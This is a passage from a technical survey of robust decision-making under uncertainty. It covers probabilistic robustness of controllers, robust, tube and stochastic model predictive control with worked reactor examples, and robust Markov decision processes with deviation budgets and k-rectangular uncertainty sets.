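Critics object that random sampling is unlikely to find a rare worst case. If one case in a million makes a system fail, a sample of 4,764 has a 99.5% chance of missing every such case. The engineer would need a sample of about 4.6 million for a 99% chance of finding at least one. The scenario guarantee still holds, since one in a million is far below 1%, but it does not limit how bad the failure would be. It is also a poor guide if something makes the failing cases more likely, as wear can in a machine or an attacker can in a computer network.

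In *Risk Analysis in Robust Control*, Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007) reply that worst-case methods also leave cases out. Any controller of the usual kind that works for a bounded range of parameters will fail for some values outside that range, and the engineer may have chosen the range badly. In a simple model of a draining tank, one parameter grows without limit as the tank empties, so no finite interval can cover every water level.

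A controller that is stable throughout an uncertainty set can still be more likely to be unstable than one that is not. Chen and colleagues compare two controllers for a system with two uncertain parameters, p and q, which are normally distributed with means of −10 and 20 and standard deviations of 10 and 5. The uncertainty set is a square that extends 17 units from the means in each direction and has a 91% probability of containing the true values. Controller A is stable everywhere in the square, while controller B is unstable in about 0.02% of it. Yet A's overall probability of being unstable is 2.3%, 112 times B's. In a second example, the ratio is about 22,000.

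Controller A fails whenever p exceeds 10, so it is stable everywhere in the square, where p is at most 7. Controller B fails only when p is more than twice q, which can happen inside the square. An engineer who requires stability over the whole square would therefore choose A, even though it is much less safe than B.

This is a good argument against trusting an arbitrary set, but a weaker one for accepting failures inside it. The square extends 17 units along both axes, although p varies twice as much as q. If the engineer measures each parameter in its own standard deviations, controller A tolerates every case up to 2 standard deviations from the means, and controller B tolerates every case up to 2.5. B then has the larger ordinary worst-case margin. The same rescaling also reverses the ranking in the second example. Knowing how much each parameter varies is therefore enough to choose the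 safer controller here, without accepting any failures inside the set.

*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis* (2007) argues that both deterministic and probabilistic margins can mislead an engineer comparing two controllers, because each reduces the system's behaviour to a single number. It recommends looking at how the fraction of stable cases falls as the uncertainty set grows, together with the probability that a set of each size contains the true parameters.

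## Robust model predictive control and its lost operating region

The structured singular value shows whether a feedback loop is stable and how strongly it responds to disturbances, but it does not deal with hard limits, such as how far a valve can open or how hot a reactor's walls can safely get. *Model predictive control* (MPC) handles such limits by optimizing while the system runs. At each step, a computer measures the system's current state and plans inputs for the next few steps, known as the *horizon*. It chooses the inputs that give the best predicted result while keeping the system within its limits. It applies only the first of these inputs, then repeats the process at the next step. The process industries, such as chemicals, are the largest users of MPC, and engineers also apply it to cars, power networks and walking robots.

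Nominal model predictive control (MPC) predicts the system's behavior as if the model were exact and there were no disturbances. Robust MPC accepts a plan only if the system stays within its limits for every disturbance in an uncertainty set. From some states, a nominal plan exists but no plan meets this requirement. The robust controller must avoid those states, so one drawback of robustness is a smaller operating region.

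### Worst cases that grow with the horizon

Suppose a chemical reaction releases heat and speeds up as it gets warmer. Let x be the difference between the reactor's temperature and its target, in degrees. Without control, this difference grows by 20% every minute:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w

Here x⁺ is the difference one minute later, u is the heating or cooling, and w is a disturbance between −1 and 1. The temperature must stay within 10 degrees of the target, and the equipment can heat or cool by at most 2.5 degrees a minute.

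If the controller fixes its inputs for the next ten minutes, the prediction can be wrong by 1 degree after one minute and by 1.2 + 1 = 2.2 degrees after two. After ten minutes, the possible error is 1 + 1.2 + 1.2² + … + 1.2⁹, or 26 degrees. The permitted range extends 10 degrees either side of the target, so no fixed plan is robust for more than six minutes.

This prediction is too cautious because it is based on a fixed plan, whereas the controller will measure the temperature every minute and correct it. Mayne (2015), in *Robust and Stochastic MPC*, notes that most proposals for nonlinear systems still optimize a fixed list of inputs. The predicted spread can then become so large that no feasible plan exists, especially for an unstable system like this reactor.

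A better prediction includes the controller's corrections. Suppose the controller adds 0.7 degrees of cooling for every degree by which the temperature exceeds the plan. A deviation then shrinks by half each minute instead of growing by 20%. The deviation is at most 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which stays below 2 degrees. The corrections can require up to 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 degrees of heating or cooling, so only 1.1 of the available 2.5 degrees remain for the plan.

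A budget of uncertainty also reduces the predicted deviation. The table shows the effect of allowing at most two full disturbances, or the equivalent in smaller ones, during the ten minutes.

| | Any disturbance every minute | Budget of two full disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 26 | 9.5 |
| Plan with feedback | 2 | 1.5 |

Without feedback, the worst two disturbances are the earliest, because their effects have the most time to grow. With feedback, they are the latest, because the controller has already corrected most of the error from earlier ones. The budget removes nearly two-thirds of the possible error without feedback, but only a quarter with it.

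Feedback is also the safer of the two ways to reduce the error, because the plan still covers every disturbance between −1 and 1.

Part of the operating region is lost whatever the controller does. At 8 degrees above target, full cooling followed by the worst disturbance gives 1.2 × 8 − 2.5 + 1 = 8.1 degrees, and the temperature keeps rising if such disturbances continue. The highest temperature any controller can hold against them is 7.5 degrees above target. A nominal controller would allow any temperature up to 10 degrees above target, so full protection removes a quarter of the operating region.

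### A budget that starts afresh with every plan

MPC makes a new plan every minute, so the engineer has to decide whether each plan should allow for two full disturbances or subtract those that have already occurred from that budget.

Suppose the reactor is 8.3 degrees above target, and each plan must end at a temperature that the planned cooling can hold. With a budget of two, the corrections need no reserve in the first minute, 0.7 degrees in the second and 1.05 in each later minute. The plan can therefore use 2.5 degrees of cooling in the first minute, 1.8 in the second and 1.45 in each later minute. The planned temperature falls to 7.46 degrees above target, then to 7.15, and continues to fall slowly, so the plan is feasible.

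Now a full disturbance raises the temperature after the first minute from 7.46 to 8.46. If the controller starts again with a budget of two, its best plan brings the temperature to 7.65 and then 7.38, but the temperature then rises again because 1.45 degrees of cooling cannot stop a temperature above 7.25 from rising. No feasible plan exists, although the disturbances have used only half of the original budget.

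If the controller instead records that one disturbance has occurred, it needs to reserve only 0.7 degrees for corrections. The plan can then use 1.8 degrees of cooling from the second minute onwards, and the temperature keeps falling.

A controller is *recursively feasible* if finding one feasible plan guarantees that it will find another at every later step. A single disturbance budget for the whole run preserves this property. Any disturbances within the remaining budget continue a sequence that the first plan allowed for, so the rest of that plan still works. Renewing the budget breaks this argument because it allows sequences that the first plan did not cover.

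But a budget for the whole run requires a much stronger assumption about the disturbances. A limit of two full disturbances may be reasonable over ten minutes, but probably not over a month. Because small disturbances also count, steady noise of 0.05 degrees a minute would use up the budget in 40 minutes. After that, the controller would plan as if nothing could disturb the reactor again.

A compromise is to allow at most two full disturbances in any ten consecutive minutes. The controller must then track when recent disturbances occurred, in effect treating the remaining budget as part of the system's state. This suits occasional events, such as a pump briefly losing power, better than continual noise.

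### Tube MPC step by step

Mayne, Seron and Raković published the standard method for protecting a linear system against every disturbance in a set in 2005. A *tube* is a sequence of sets around the planned trajectory that contains every trajectory the disturbances could produce. For the reactor, the method works as follows:

1. Before operation starts, the engineer chooses the feedback and calculates the largest deviation it allows. With the correction of 0.7, the tube extends 2 degrees either side of the plan.
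2. The engineer tightens the limits by the amount that the deviations and corrections may need. The planned temperature must stay within 8 degrees of the target instead of 10, and the planned heating or cooling within 1.1 degrees instead of 2.5.
3. Every minute, the controller measures the temperature and makes a nominal plan within the tightened limits. The plan may start from any temperature within 2 degrees of the measured one. It must end in a *terminal set*, where the feedback alone can keep the system within its limits from then on.
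4. The controller applies the first planned input plus the correction for the difference between the measured and planned temperatures.

Suppose the reactor is 6 degrees above target and the plan starts at 4.5, with 1.1 degrees of cooling. The controller adds a correction of 1.05 for the deviation of 1.5, so it cools by 2.15 degrees in total. A minute later the planned temperature is 4.3 degrees above target, and the real one is 5.05 plus the disturbance. The deviation is now between −0.25 and 1.75, which is still within the tube.

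This always works, because a deviation of at most 2 becomes at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2 after the next disturbance. The rest of the old plan can therefore still be used at the next minute, and the terminal set allows one more step to be added at the end. The controller never runs out of feasible plans as long as the disturbances stay within their bounds.

The controller needs no more computation during operation than nominal MPC, because the engineer has already worked out the tube. But a short horizon shrinks the operating region. In this example, the feedback alone can take over once the planned temperature is within about 1.6 degrees of the target. The controller accepts starting temperatures up to 6.9 degrees above target if it has ten minutes to reach that range, and up to 7.4 if it has twenty. The limit for any controller is 7.5.

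### The shape of the tube

In the reactor, a deviation is a single number, and the tube removes almost none of the operating region once the horizon is long enough. A system with several state variables needs a tube with a multidimensional cross-section. The engineer usually fixes the shape of the cross-section in advance, and the controller only moves and scales it. If the shape does not match the way disturbances spread through the system, the tube has to include many states that the system could never reach.

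Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Closed-loop Model Predictive Control via System Level Synthesis*, show how much the shape of the tube's cross-section can matter. They simulated a standard test system that behaves like a cart pushed along a track, with small model errors and small disturbances. With a square cross-section, the predicted tube kept growing, and no plan was feasible beyond a horizon of seven steps. When the cross-section was instead the set of deviations that disturbances could produce under the feedback, plans stayed feasible for long horizons, and at ten steps the certified operating region was close to the exact one.

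Calculating the tube's growth more precisely gives a smaller tube but needs more variables. Köhler, Andina and colleagues (2019), in *Linear robust adaptive model predictive control*, compared several ways of calculating it for a mass on a spring, with uncertain stiffness and damping and a small disturbing force. They predicted 14 steps ahead along the same trajectory with each method.

| Method | Tube size at the end of the horizon | Variables | Inequality constraints |
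|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shape, with growth optimized in detail | 0.75 | 18,173 | 18,228 |
| Shape with independently moving sides | 0.83 | 266 | 1,092 |
| Köhler and colleagues' method | 0.87 | 30 | 1,092 |
| Simplified version of their method | 2.48 | 30 | 336 |
| Nominal MPC | no tube | 14 | 84 |

Köhler and colleagues' method describes the size of the tube with one number per step. Its tube is 16% larger than the smallest one, but it needs about one six-hundredth as many variables. The simplified version has fewer constraints because it uses a cruder bound on the effect of the uncertain stiffness and damping, but this nearly triples the tube's size. The tube is then too large to use here, because the terminal condition requires a size below 1.

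Köhler and colleagues point out that these ratios depend on the problem. They centred the two more detailed tubes on the trajectory from their own method, which may have made those tubes larger than necessary. Even so, the results suggest that an engineer can often avoid most of the computation without losing much of the operating region, but needs to test the simplification first.

### Choosing the feedback along with the plan

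In standard tube MPC, the engineer chooses the feedback before operation, and a poor choice shrinks the operating region more than necessary. In the reactor, a correction of 0.7 per degree requires reserves of 2 degrees of temperature and 1.4 of cooling. A correction of 1.2 per degree would cancel each deviation completely within a minute and reduce the reserves to 1 degree of temperature and 1.2 of cooling.

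Larger systems rarely have one feedback that is best everywhere. Strong corrections keep the tube narrow but may use too much of the input, so the best choice depends on which limit the system is close to. Gramlich and colleagues say that fixing the feedback in advance unavoidably makes the controller conservative.

The obvious remedy is to optimize the corrections along with the plan, but this problem is not convex because the effect of each correction depends on the deviations, which depend on earlier corrections. Engineers avoid this difficulty by describing each input as a response to past disturbances instead of to the current deviation. The controller can calculate a past disturbance from its measurements, since w = x⁺ − 1.2x − u. The feedback that cancels deviations within a minute then becomes a rule to cool by an extra 1.2w in the minute after a disturbance w and make no further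 correction for it. If the model is exact, optimizing such responses is a convex problem and allows the same behaviour as linear feedback on the state.

Chen and colleagues extended this idea to systems with model errors. Their method optimizes how disturbances affect future states and inputs, and the engineer does not have to choose a tube shape. In the cart example, it certified nearly all the starting states from which any controller could succeed. It also took less time than tube MPC over a wide range of horizons. The number of variables grows with the square of the horizon, but it is only 726 for the cart with a ten-step horizon.

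Gramlich and colleagues compared more methods on another system with two state variables. They took a grid of 100 starting states, calculated exactly which ones were feasible, and measured the fraction of the feasible states that each method certified. A later version of Chen and colleagues' method certified the largest fraction. Gramlich and colleagues' own method, which also optimizes the feedback during operation, did at least as well as the best of the remaining six. Four of the six were tube methods, including Köhler and colleagues'.

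Gramlich and colleagues gave the other methods one advantage by supplying the exact feasible region as their terminal set, which takes a lot of computation for larger systems. Their own method did not use it. The winning method also came without a proof of recursive feasibility, whereas theirs has one. Accepting more starting states is less useful if the controller may later reach a state from which it has no feasible plan.

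All these tests used systems with two state variables. Chen and colleagues say earlier studies were limited to similarly small examples, which they take as a sign of how difficult the problem is. Exact regions are available for comparison only in such small systems, so nobody knows how the methods would rank on a large chemical plant.

### Learning what is constant

Some unknown quantities, such as the stiffness of a spring, do not change from minute to minute. Most tube methods nevertheless allow them to take a new worst-case value at every step, because this makes the tube easier to calculate. The uncertainty set then contains many sequences of values that cannot happen.

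A controller can remove some of them by learning from its own measurements. Suppose the reactor's disturbance is the sum of a constant heat leak b, between −0.8 and 0.8, and noise between −0.2 and 0.2. Before operation, the controller has to allow for any disturbance between −1 and 1. In the first minute it measures a disturbance of 0.45, so b must lie between 0.25 and 0.65. In the second minute it measures 0.15, so b must lie between −0.05 and 0.35. Together, the two measurements show that b is between 0.25 and 0.35.

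The plan can now offset a leak of 0.3, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.05 for the leak and 0.2 for the noise. The tube shrinks from 2 degrees to 0.5. The highest temperature the controller can safely hold rises from 7.5 to 9.75 degrees above target.

Unlike a budget, this shrinks the set without excluding anything that could still happen. The true leak stays inside the interval as long as it is constant and the noise stays within its bounds. If the leak changes slowly, as it might when dirt builds up in a pipe, old measurements can exclude the current value. Köhler and colleagues allow for this by widening the interval from each measurement according to the measurement's age and the fastest rate at which the leak can change.

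In one example, a controller repeatedly moved a mass on a spring between two positions. When the controller learned the stiffness and damping from the last ten steps, the mass followed the commands much more closely, and computing time increased by only about 2%.

The proof of recursive feasibility requires the uncertainty set to keep its shape as it shrinks. The set is a cube, so every unknown has an interval of the same width after scaling. If the controller learns the damping accurately but not the stiffness, the cube remains as wide as the interval for the stiffness. A box with different side lengths would be less conservative, but the proof does not cover it.

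In *Adaptive Tube MPC* (Dey and Bhasin, 2026), the controller updates its model, the feedback, the shape of the tube and the terminal set as it learns. The engineer therefore does not need to find a single feedback that works for every possible system in the original set. Such a feedback may not exist. But a new model and feedback can leave the controller without a feasible plan, even if the uncertainty has shrunk. In that case, it returns to the previous model and feedback, for which a feasible plan still exists.

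In a simulation with two state variables, Dey and Bhasin's tubes were noticeably smaller than those of a standard method with a fixed shape, and the system approached its target faster and at a lower total cost. Some of the improvement came from a better bound on the effect of model errors, which made their tube smaller even without learning.

That bound depends on the system's state. If the reactor's growth factor could be anywhere between 1.15 and 1.25 instead of exactly 1.2, the error is up to 0.5 degrees when the temperature is 10 degrees from target, but only up to 0.05 degrees when it is 1 degree away. A method that treats model errors as an ordinary disturbance, with one bound for the whole operating range, has to allow for 0.5 degrees everywhere. Dey and Bhasin's method calculates which states the system can reach from its current one and uses a separate bound for each step of the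 plan.

Ghiasi, Kiumarsi and Modares (2025), in *Safe Navigation with Zonotopic Tubes*, avoid the same problem by separating errors in the model from their effect on the deviations under feedback. They also use physical knowledge to rule out models and disturbances that fit the measurements but are physically impossible. Their simulations showed a larger feasible region after a small amount of data.

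These adaptive methods have to recalculate their uncertainty sets while the system is running, and Dey and Bhasin say this computation is the main thing they still want to reduce. Each measurement can also make the set's description more complicated, so the controller may eventually have to stop refining the set.

### Accepting occasional violations

Stochastic MPC replaces a requirement that must always hold with a *chance constraint*, which must hold with a chosen probability. This is necessary if the disturbances are unbounded, as with a normal distribution, because no plan can then keep the system within its limits in every case. Limits on the inputs must still always hold, since a fully open valve, for example, cannot open further. Mayne complains that researchers sometimes ignore this.

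The room a chance constraint saves depends on the distribution of the disturbances. Suppose the reactor's disturbances are independent and every value between −1 and 1 is equally likely. With the correction of 0.7, the deviation exceeds about 1.1 degrees in 5% of minutes, so a controller that accepts this risk at the upper limit can reduce its reserve from 2 degrees to 1.1. If each disturbance is instead either −1 or 1 with equal probability, the deviation is spread evenly between −2 and 2, and accepting the same 5% risk reduces the reserve only to 1.8 degrees.

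In Bertsimas and Sim's problems, accepting a small risk helped much more when a constraint contained many independent errors of similar size. The feedback prevents that larger benefit here because it halves each deviation every minute. Only the last few disturbances matter, and they are too few to cancel reliably.

At a risk of 5% per minute, the temperature will exceed the real limit for about 72 minutes a day if the plan stays at its tightened limit all day. If a shared cause, such as cooling water that stays too warm, keeps the disturbances near 1 for hours, the temperature will soon exceed the real limit every minute.

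Recursive feasibility is harder to prove as well. If disturbances are unbounded, a single large one can push the system to a state from which no plan satisfies the constraints. Mayne concluded in 2015 that stochastic MPC still had no fully satisfactory terminal conditions. Researchers had mostly responded by assuming bounded disturbances or omitting the state constraints.

### Mayne's case for simpler controllers

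Mayne, who helped establish tube MPC, argued that much of the research on robust and stochastic MPC was too complex for the process industries. A car manufacturer can pay experts to design one controller for many vehicles. Chemical plants differ from one another, and the people who maintain their controllers are usually not specialists. They need to understand what the controller is doing, and it helps if they can see the temperatures and pressures it predicts. A plan that allows for every disturbance but predicts the real trajectory badly does not show them where the plant is heading.

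The problems can also be too large to solve in time. Mayne describes a modest plant with 150 state variables, 50 inputs and about 50 limits on its outputs. Even nominal MPC is limited to a horizon of at most ten steps for a plant of this size. Protecting the plan against several thousand random disturbance sequences, as the scenario approach requires, creates about 100,000 constraints. Large plants can have 283 inputs and more than 600 outputs.

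This criticism applies mainly to stochastic methods and to nonlinear systems, where the width of the tube changes along the trajectory and is hard to calculate. For a linear system with bounded disturbances, Mayne considers it easy to calculate the tube and tighten the limits in advance.

For nonlinear systems, Mayne suggests doing the difficult work at the design stage. The controller makes a nominal plan within tightened limits, perhaps half the real ones, then uses ordinary MPC to bring the system back towards this plan after each disturbance. The engineer searches beforehand for a tightening that keeps the system within its real limits for all the disturbances or, as in the scenario approach, for a large random sample of them. Mayne presents the idea as evidence that simpler controllers are possible and expects other researchers to improve on it.

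Others go further and use nominal MPC with no special protection. It still has some robustness, because it measures the state and replans at every step. In the process industries, engineers also put *soft* limits on temperatures and other states instead of hard ones. The plan may exceed a soft limit at a penalty, so the controller always has a feasible plan.

Nominal MPC works well for holding the reactor at 5 degrees above target. A full disturbance raises the temperature to 6, and 2.2 degrees of cooling bring it back within a minute. A robust controller would allow the same temperature, so its added protection would make no difference. At 9 degrees above target, nominal MPC is no longer safe. Two full disturbances in a row raise the temperature to 10 and then to 10.5, even with full cooling. If no more follow, it falls back below the limit of 10 within two minutes. Whether this is acceptable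 depends on whether the limit protects product quality or the reactor walls.

Mayne also recalls a 1969 warning by the control theorist Murray Wonham that modelling random disturbances explicitly would bring only marginal improvements unless the disturbances were very large, in which case "the system is useless anyway". Mayne hopes Wonham was wrong, but thinks researchers should compare their stochastic controllers with conventional MPC to find out.

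However, Chen and colleagues cite a proof that an arbitrarily small disturbance can make some systems unstable under nominal MPC. An engineer who relies on nominal MPC therefore has to check that their system is not one of them.

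## Sequential decisions when only a few things may go wrong

Each disturbance in the reactor could change the temperature by at most a known number of degrees. In many other sequential decisions, the uncertain quantity is a probability, such as the chance that a treatment will work. The standard model for these problems is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of states, the actions available in each state, a reward for each action, and *transition probabilities*, which give the chance of moving to each next state and depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* assigns an action to each state, and the usual goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

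If all the numbers are known and the number of steps is fixed, *backward induction* finds this policy. It calculates the best action and its value for every state at the last step, uses those values to choose the best actions one step earlier, and continues back to the start.

A *robust MDP* replaces the known probabilities or rewards with an uncertainty set. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst member of the set. This protects the average result against a wrong model, but a single run can still turn out badly by chance.

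### Rectangular sets

An uncertainty set is *rectangular* if the possible values in each state do not depend on the true values in the other states. A rectangular set is the sequential version of the box, and it allows every state to take its worst values at once.

Suppose a patient has to get through five stages of recovery. At each stage, the treatment has an estimated 90% chance of success, but the true chance could be as low as 80%. The estimates give a 59% chance of full recovery. The worst case in the rectangular set is 80% at every stage, which lowers the chance of full recovery to 33%. If at most one stage could be worse than estimated, the worst-case chance would be 52%.

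Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, also use a patient's health to show why rectangular sets can be too conservative. Genes may affect how the patient responds to treatment in several states of health. If a gene makes a treatment less effective early in the disease but more effective later, a rectangular set still includes a patient who responds badly throughout, although no such patient exists.

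Researchers use rectangular sets because these let them find the worst case for each state separately and still use backward induction. Without rectangularity, the problem is usually intractable. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves that for general sets it is NP-hard even to calculate the worst-case value of a fixed policy. *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2025) concludes that rectangular sets of this kind are the only ones that are tractable "in all generality".

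### At most D deviations

In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) proposed a budget for robust MDPs, inspired by Bertsimas and Sim's. They start with a nominal model and a set of possible deviations for each state, then allow at most D deviations across all states. Setting D to 0 gives the nominal problem, and setting it to the number of states gives the rectangular one.

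They describe the problem as a game between the decision maker and an imaginary opponent called nature, who chooses the deviations that do the most harm. The game has two versions:

- In the *non-adaptive* version, nature chooses which states deviate before the process starts, and the decision maker never observes the deviations.
- In the *adaptive* version, nature decides at each step whether to deviate, after seeing the current state and the decision maker's action. The decision maker then learns whether a deviation occurred.

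Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and a deviation in either would cause a loss of 10. The budget allows one deviation. If nature is non-adaptive, the deviation is assigned to one state in advance, so the expected loss is 5. If nature is adaptive, the deviation occurs in whichever state the process reaches, so the loss is always 10.

The non-adaptive version is nevertheless harder to solve. Mannor and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even if the possible values in each state form a single line segment. It is tractable if only the rewards are uncertain and the set for each state is simple enough to optimize over. The adaptive version is tractable even when both rewards and transition probabilities are uncertain, because the remaining budget can be added to the state.

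### Two flights and one storm

Let v(s, d) be the best guaranteed reward from state s onwards when nature can still deviate d times. For each action, nature compares two options:

- Keep the nominal model. The result is the nominal reward plus the expected value of the next state with budget d.
- Deviate. The result is the worst reward that a deviation can cause, counting the value of the next state with budget d − 1.

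Nature takes the lower result, and the decision maker chooses the action that makes this result highest. When d = 0, only the nominal model remains. Backward induction therefore works as usual, except that it calculates a value for every combination of state and remaining budget.

Suppose a helicopter pilot has to make two supply flights. The coastal route always allows 6 crates. The mountain route allows 10 in normal weather, but a storm cuts that to 4 on the first flight and to none on the second. The nominal forecast is no storms, and D is 1.

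The calculation starts with the second flight. If the storm has already happened, the mountain route delivers 10 crates. If a storm is still possible, the mountain route guarantees nothing, so the pilot should take the coastal route and deliver 6.

On the first flight, the mountain route leads to 10 + 6 = 16 crates without a storm and 4 + 10 = 14 with one, so it guarantees 14. The coastal route guarantees 6 + 6 = 12. The pilot should therefore start with the mountains.

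| Storms allowed for | First flight | Second flight | Guaranteed crates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mountains | Mountains | 20 |
| 1 | Mountains | Mountains after a storm, otherwise coast | 14 |
| 2 | Coast | Coast | 12 |

The budget of one lowers the price of robustness from 8 crates to 6. This saving depends on what the pilot learns between flights. A pilot who had to choose both routes in advance could guarantee only 12 crates, or an average of 12.4 by choosing them at random.

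The method needs D + 1 copies of each state, and the computing time grows in proportion to D. For processes without a fixed end, Mannor and colleagues also let later deviations use up less of the budget. If the amount a deviation uses falls by 1% with each step, for example, a total budget of 5 would allow deviations at every step from the 300th onwards, provided there had been none before. Another extension counts a small deviation as a fraction of a unit, as Bertsimas and Sim's budget does.

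### Choosing D

Mannor and colleagues give a formula for choosing D when states deviate independently. Let m be the expected number of deviations and δ the acceptable probability of exceeding the budget. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of deviations is at most

D = m + (L/3)(1 + √(1 + 18m/L)), where L = ln(1/δ).

Suppose each of 100 states deviates with probability 0.01, so m = 1. For 99% coverage, L is 4.61 and D is about 5.9. For a failure probability of one in a billion, L is 20.7 and D is about 17.35. Since the number of deviations is a whole number, budgets of 5 and 17 are enough. An exact calculation gives 4 and 11, so the formula is somewhat cautious. The rectangular set protects against all 100 states deviating together, which has a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰.

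As with Bertsimas and Sim's budget, the share of states to protect falls as the number of states grows. With 10,000 states and the same 1% chance of deviation, the formula gives a budget of about 132 for 99% coverage, or 1.3% of the states. In the adaptive version, the same formula applies to steps instead of states, because a state can deviate on one visit and behave normally on the next.

This formula limits the probability that the true model lies outside the set, whereas Bertsimas and Sim's bounds limited the probability that a constraint fails. The formula assumes that each deviation stays within the range the modeller chose for it. The optimization needs no probability distribution, which Mannor and colleagues count as an advantage, but anyone who uses the formula to choose D has to estimate how often deviations occur.

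Mannor and colleagues tested the adaptive version on a shop that orders stock every day for 100 days. The shop starts empty and can hold 20 items, which it buys for 5 each and sells for 50. Holding n items costs 2n² a day, and failing to serve n customers costs 7n². The daily number of customers usually follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10, but on a "rush" day 20 arrive. They ran 100,000 simulations, using three different probabilities of a rush.

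A policy with a budget close to the expected number of rushes earned about as much as the best policy for a manager who knows how likely rushes are. The nominal policy and the policy that allowed for a rush every day both did worse.

The costs help explain this. Leaving aside the purchase price, holding 20 items instead of 10 costs an extra 600 on a day with 10 customers. On a rush day, it improves the result by 600, from a loss of 400 to a gain of 200. Holding 20 is therefore better than holding 10 only if at least about half of all days are rushes.

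The simulation measured average earnings, so it does not show that the expected number of deviations is a safe budget. If each day had a 1% chance of a rush, a budget of one, the expected number, would be too small in 26% of 100-day periods. The simulated rushes were also independent, as the formula assumes.

### When one deviation makes another more likely

Independence matters at least as much here as it did for Bertsimas and Sim. Suppose one year in 20 is bad, each of the 100 states deviates with probability 20% in a bad year, and none deviates in other years. Each state still deviates with an average probability of 1%, so the formula gives the same budgets. But the number of deviations exceeds 5 in about 5% of years instead of fewer than 1%, and it exceeds 17 in about 3.6% of years instead of the intended one in a billion.

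A shared cause also makes the policy dangerous. In the helicopter example, the pilot returns to the mountains after a storm because the budget rules out another. If storms tend to come in groups, this is when the mountains are most dangerous. A second storm would leave the pilot with 4 crates in total, compared with 12 under full protection. Returning to the mountains is better on average than taking the coast only if the chance of a second storm is below 40%.

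The proof is still sound, because the policy delivers at least 14 crates whenever there is at most one storm. But the decision maker becomes less careful after each deviation, so underestimating the budget can do more harm than it would with a fixed plan.

### k-rectangular sets

*Robust MDPs with k-rectangular uncertainty* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2016) generalized the budget to other links between the uncertain values in different states. As the process runs, the decision maker learns the true values in the states it has visited, which may rule out some values in the rest. An uncertainty set is *k-rectangular* if, for any group of states, whatever the decision maker learns in the other states leaves one of at most k sets of possible values for the group.

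For an ordinary rectangular set, k is 1, because knowing the values in one state doesn't narrow the possibilities in the others. For a budget of D deviations, k is D + 1, because only the number of deviations remaining matters, and it ranges from 0 to D. The decision maker can solve the problem by adding the current set of possibilities to the state, which multiplies the number of states by at most k.

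This framework can also represent a shared cause. Suppose the pilot knows that there will be storms on both flights or on neither, and can see the weather over the mountains from the coast. Before the first flight, the second could be stormy or calm. After the first flight, the pilot knows which, so k is 3.

Starting with the mountains guarantees only 4 + 6 = 10 crates, so the pilot should take the coast first. If the weather is calm, the pilot then switches to the mountains and delivers 16 crates in total. If there is a storm, the pilot stays on the coast and delivers 12. The guarantee is no better than under full protection, but the pilot delivers 4 more crates in good weather. A storm now makes the pilot more careful, whereas under the budget it made the pilot less careful.

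Grand-Clément's monograph, dated November 2026, treats both models as special cases of non-rectangular uncertainty that remain tractable under additional assumptions. It rewrites the budget model as a game in which both players see the state and the number of deviations so far. The best action in a state may change from one visit to the next, but the decision maker needs to remember only the number of deviations.

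Grand-Clément also points out that k can be very large. If the true model comes from one of ten rectangular sets and the decision maker does not know which, up to 1,023 combinations of sets can remain possible. It is unclear how to extend k-rectangular sets to processes that run indefinitely, because the method assumes that the process visits each state at most once.

The monograph covers another way to link states, in which all the transition probabilities are fixed mixtures of a few uncertain *factors*. This often makes the worst case no less pessimistic, though it seems a natural way to describe a shared cause. If rewards do not depend on the next state, the worst-case value is the same as for a rectangular set with the same range for each state and action. If they do, calculating the worst case can be NP-hard even with a single factor. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets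 in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes a mixed model for decision makers who believe that only some of the states share factors.

### Knowing when a deviation has occurred

Grand-Clément calls the information the budget model requires "a significant departure" from ordinary robust MDPs. A decision maker normally sees which state comes next, but not the probabilities that produced it. A single outcome proves that a deviation occurred only if that outcome was impossible under the nominal model.

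Suppose deviations occur on 1% of days and raise the probability that a bridge is closed from 1% to 50%. If a driver finds the bridge closed, the probability that a deviation has occurred is only 34%. On half of the days with a deviation, the bridge is open and the driver notices nothing.

The guarantee of 14 crates can fail if the helicopter pilot misjudges whether a storm has already happened. If the pilot wrongly believes that one has, the pilot may fly into the real storm on the second flight and deliver 10 + 0 = 10 crates. If the pilot fails to recognize a storm on the first flight, the pilot takes the coastal route afterwards and delivers 4 + 6 = 10.

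Mannor and colleagues write that a decision maker can count deviations with confidence when an outside signal reveals them, such as a visible storm or a company's bankruptcy, or when their results would be very unlikely under the nominal model. In these cases, they suggest counting every suspicious event as a deviation and adding one or two to the budget to allow for false alarms.

This would work well in their shop. On a normal day, there is about a 0.35% chance that 20 or more customers arrive. Over 100 normal days, there is a 29% chance of at least one false alarm but only a 0.5% chance of more than two. It would not help the driver at the bridge, who sees about two false alarms for every real deviation that closes the bridge and misses half of the deviations.

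If the same task repeats many times, statistics can help. *Practicable Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu, 2018) presents an algorithm that at first assumes every state and action has fixed but unknown probabilities. It then checks whether the results are worse than fixed probabilities would explain. If they are, it starts to protect against an adversary at that state and action. The check can miss an adversary that does little harm, but the rewards are then satisfactory anyway. However, the check relies on a pattern over many visits, and Xu's simulation ran for three million steps. A pilot could not use it after one flight to find out whether the budget has been used up.

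When the unknown probabilities are fixed, decision makers can use the links between states without counting deviations. In *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker consider a Mars rover that communicates through two unreliable satellite channels. The chance that communication succeeds at each position is a known mixture of the two channels' unknown reliabilities.

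Suppose data from two positions show that each channel's reliability is between 60% and 80%. At a third position, the rover has collected so little data that the chance of success could be between 30% and 90%. Knowing that this position relies equally on both channels narrows the range to between 60% and 80%. The method can also give a range for a position where the rover has never tried to communicate.

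The resulting set is not rectangular, so finding the best policy for it is NP-hard in general. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore enclose it in slightly larger rectangular sets, for which the problem is easier to solve. Because these contain the whole original set, they keep its coverage. In tests on established benchmarks, the method gave much tighter estimates than separate intervals for each transition. It requires the engineer to know how the positions depend on the channels, and the channels' reliabilities to stay the same, but failures at different positions need not be independent.

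## Verifying programs and neural networks against a limited number of faults

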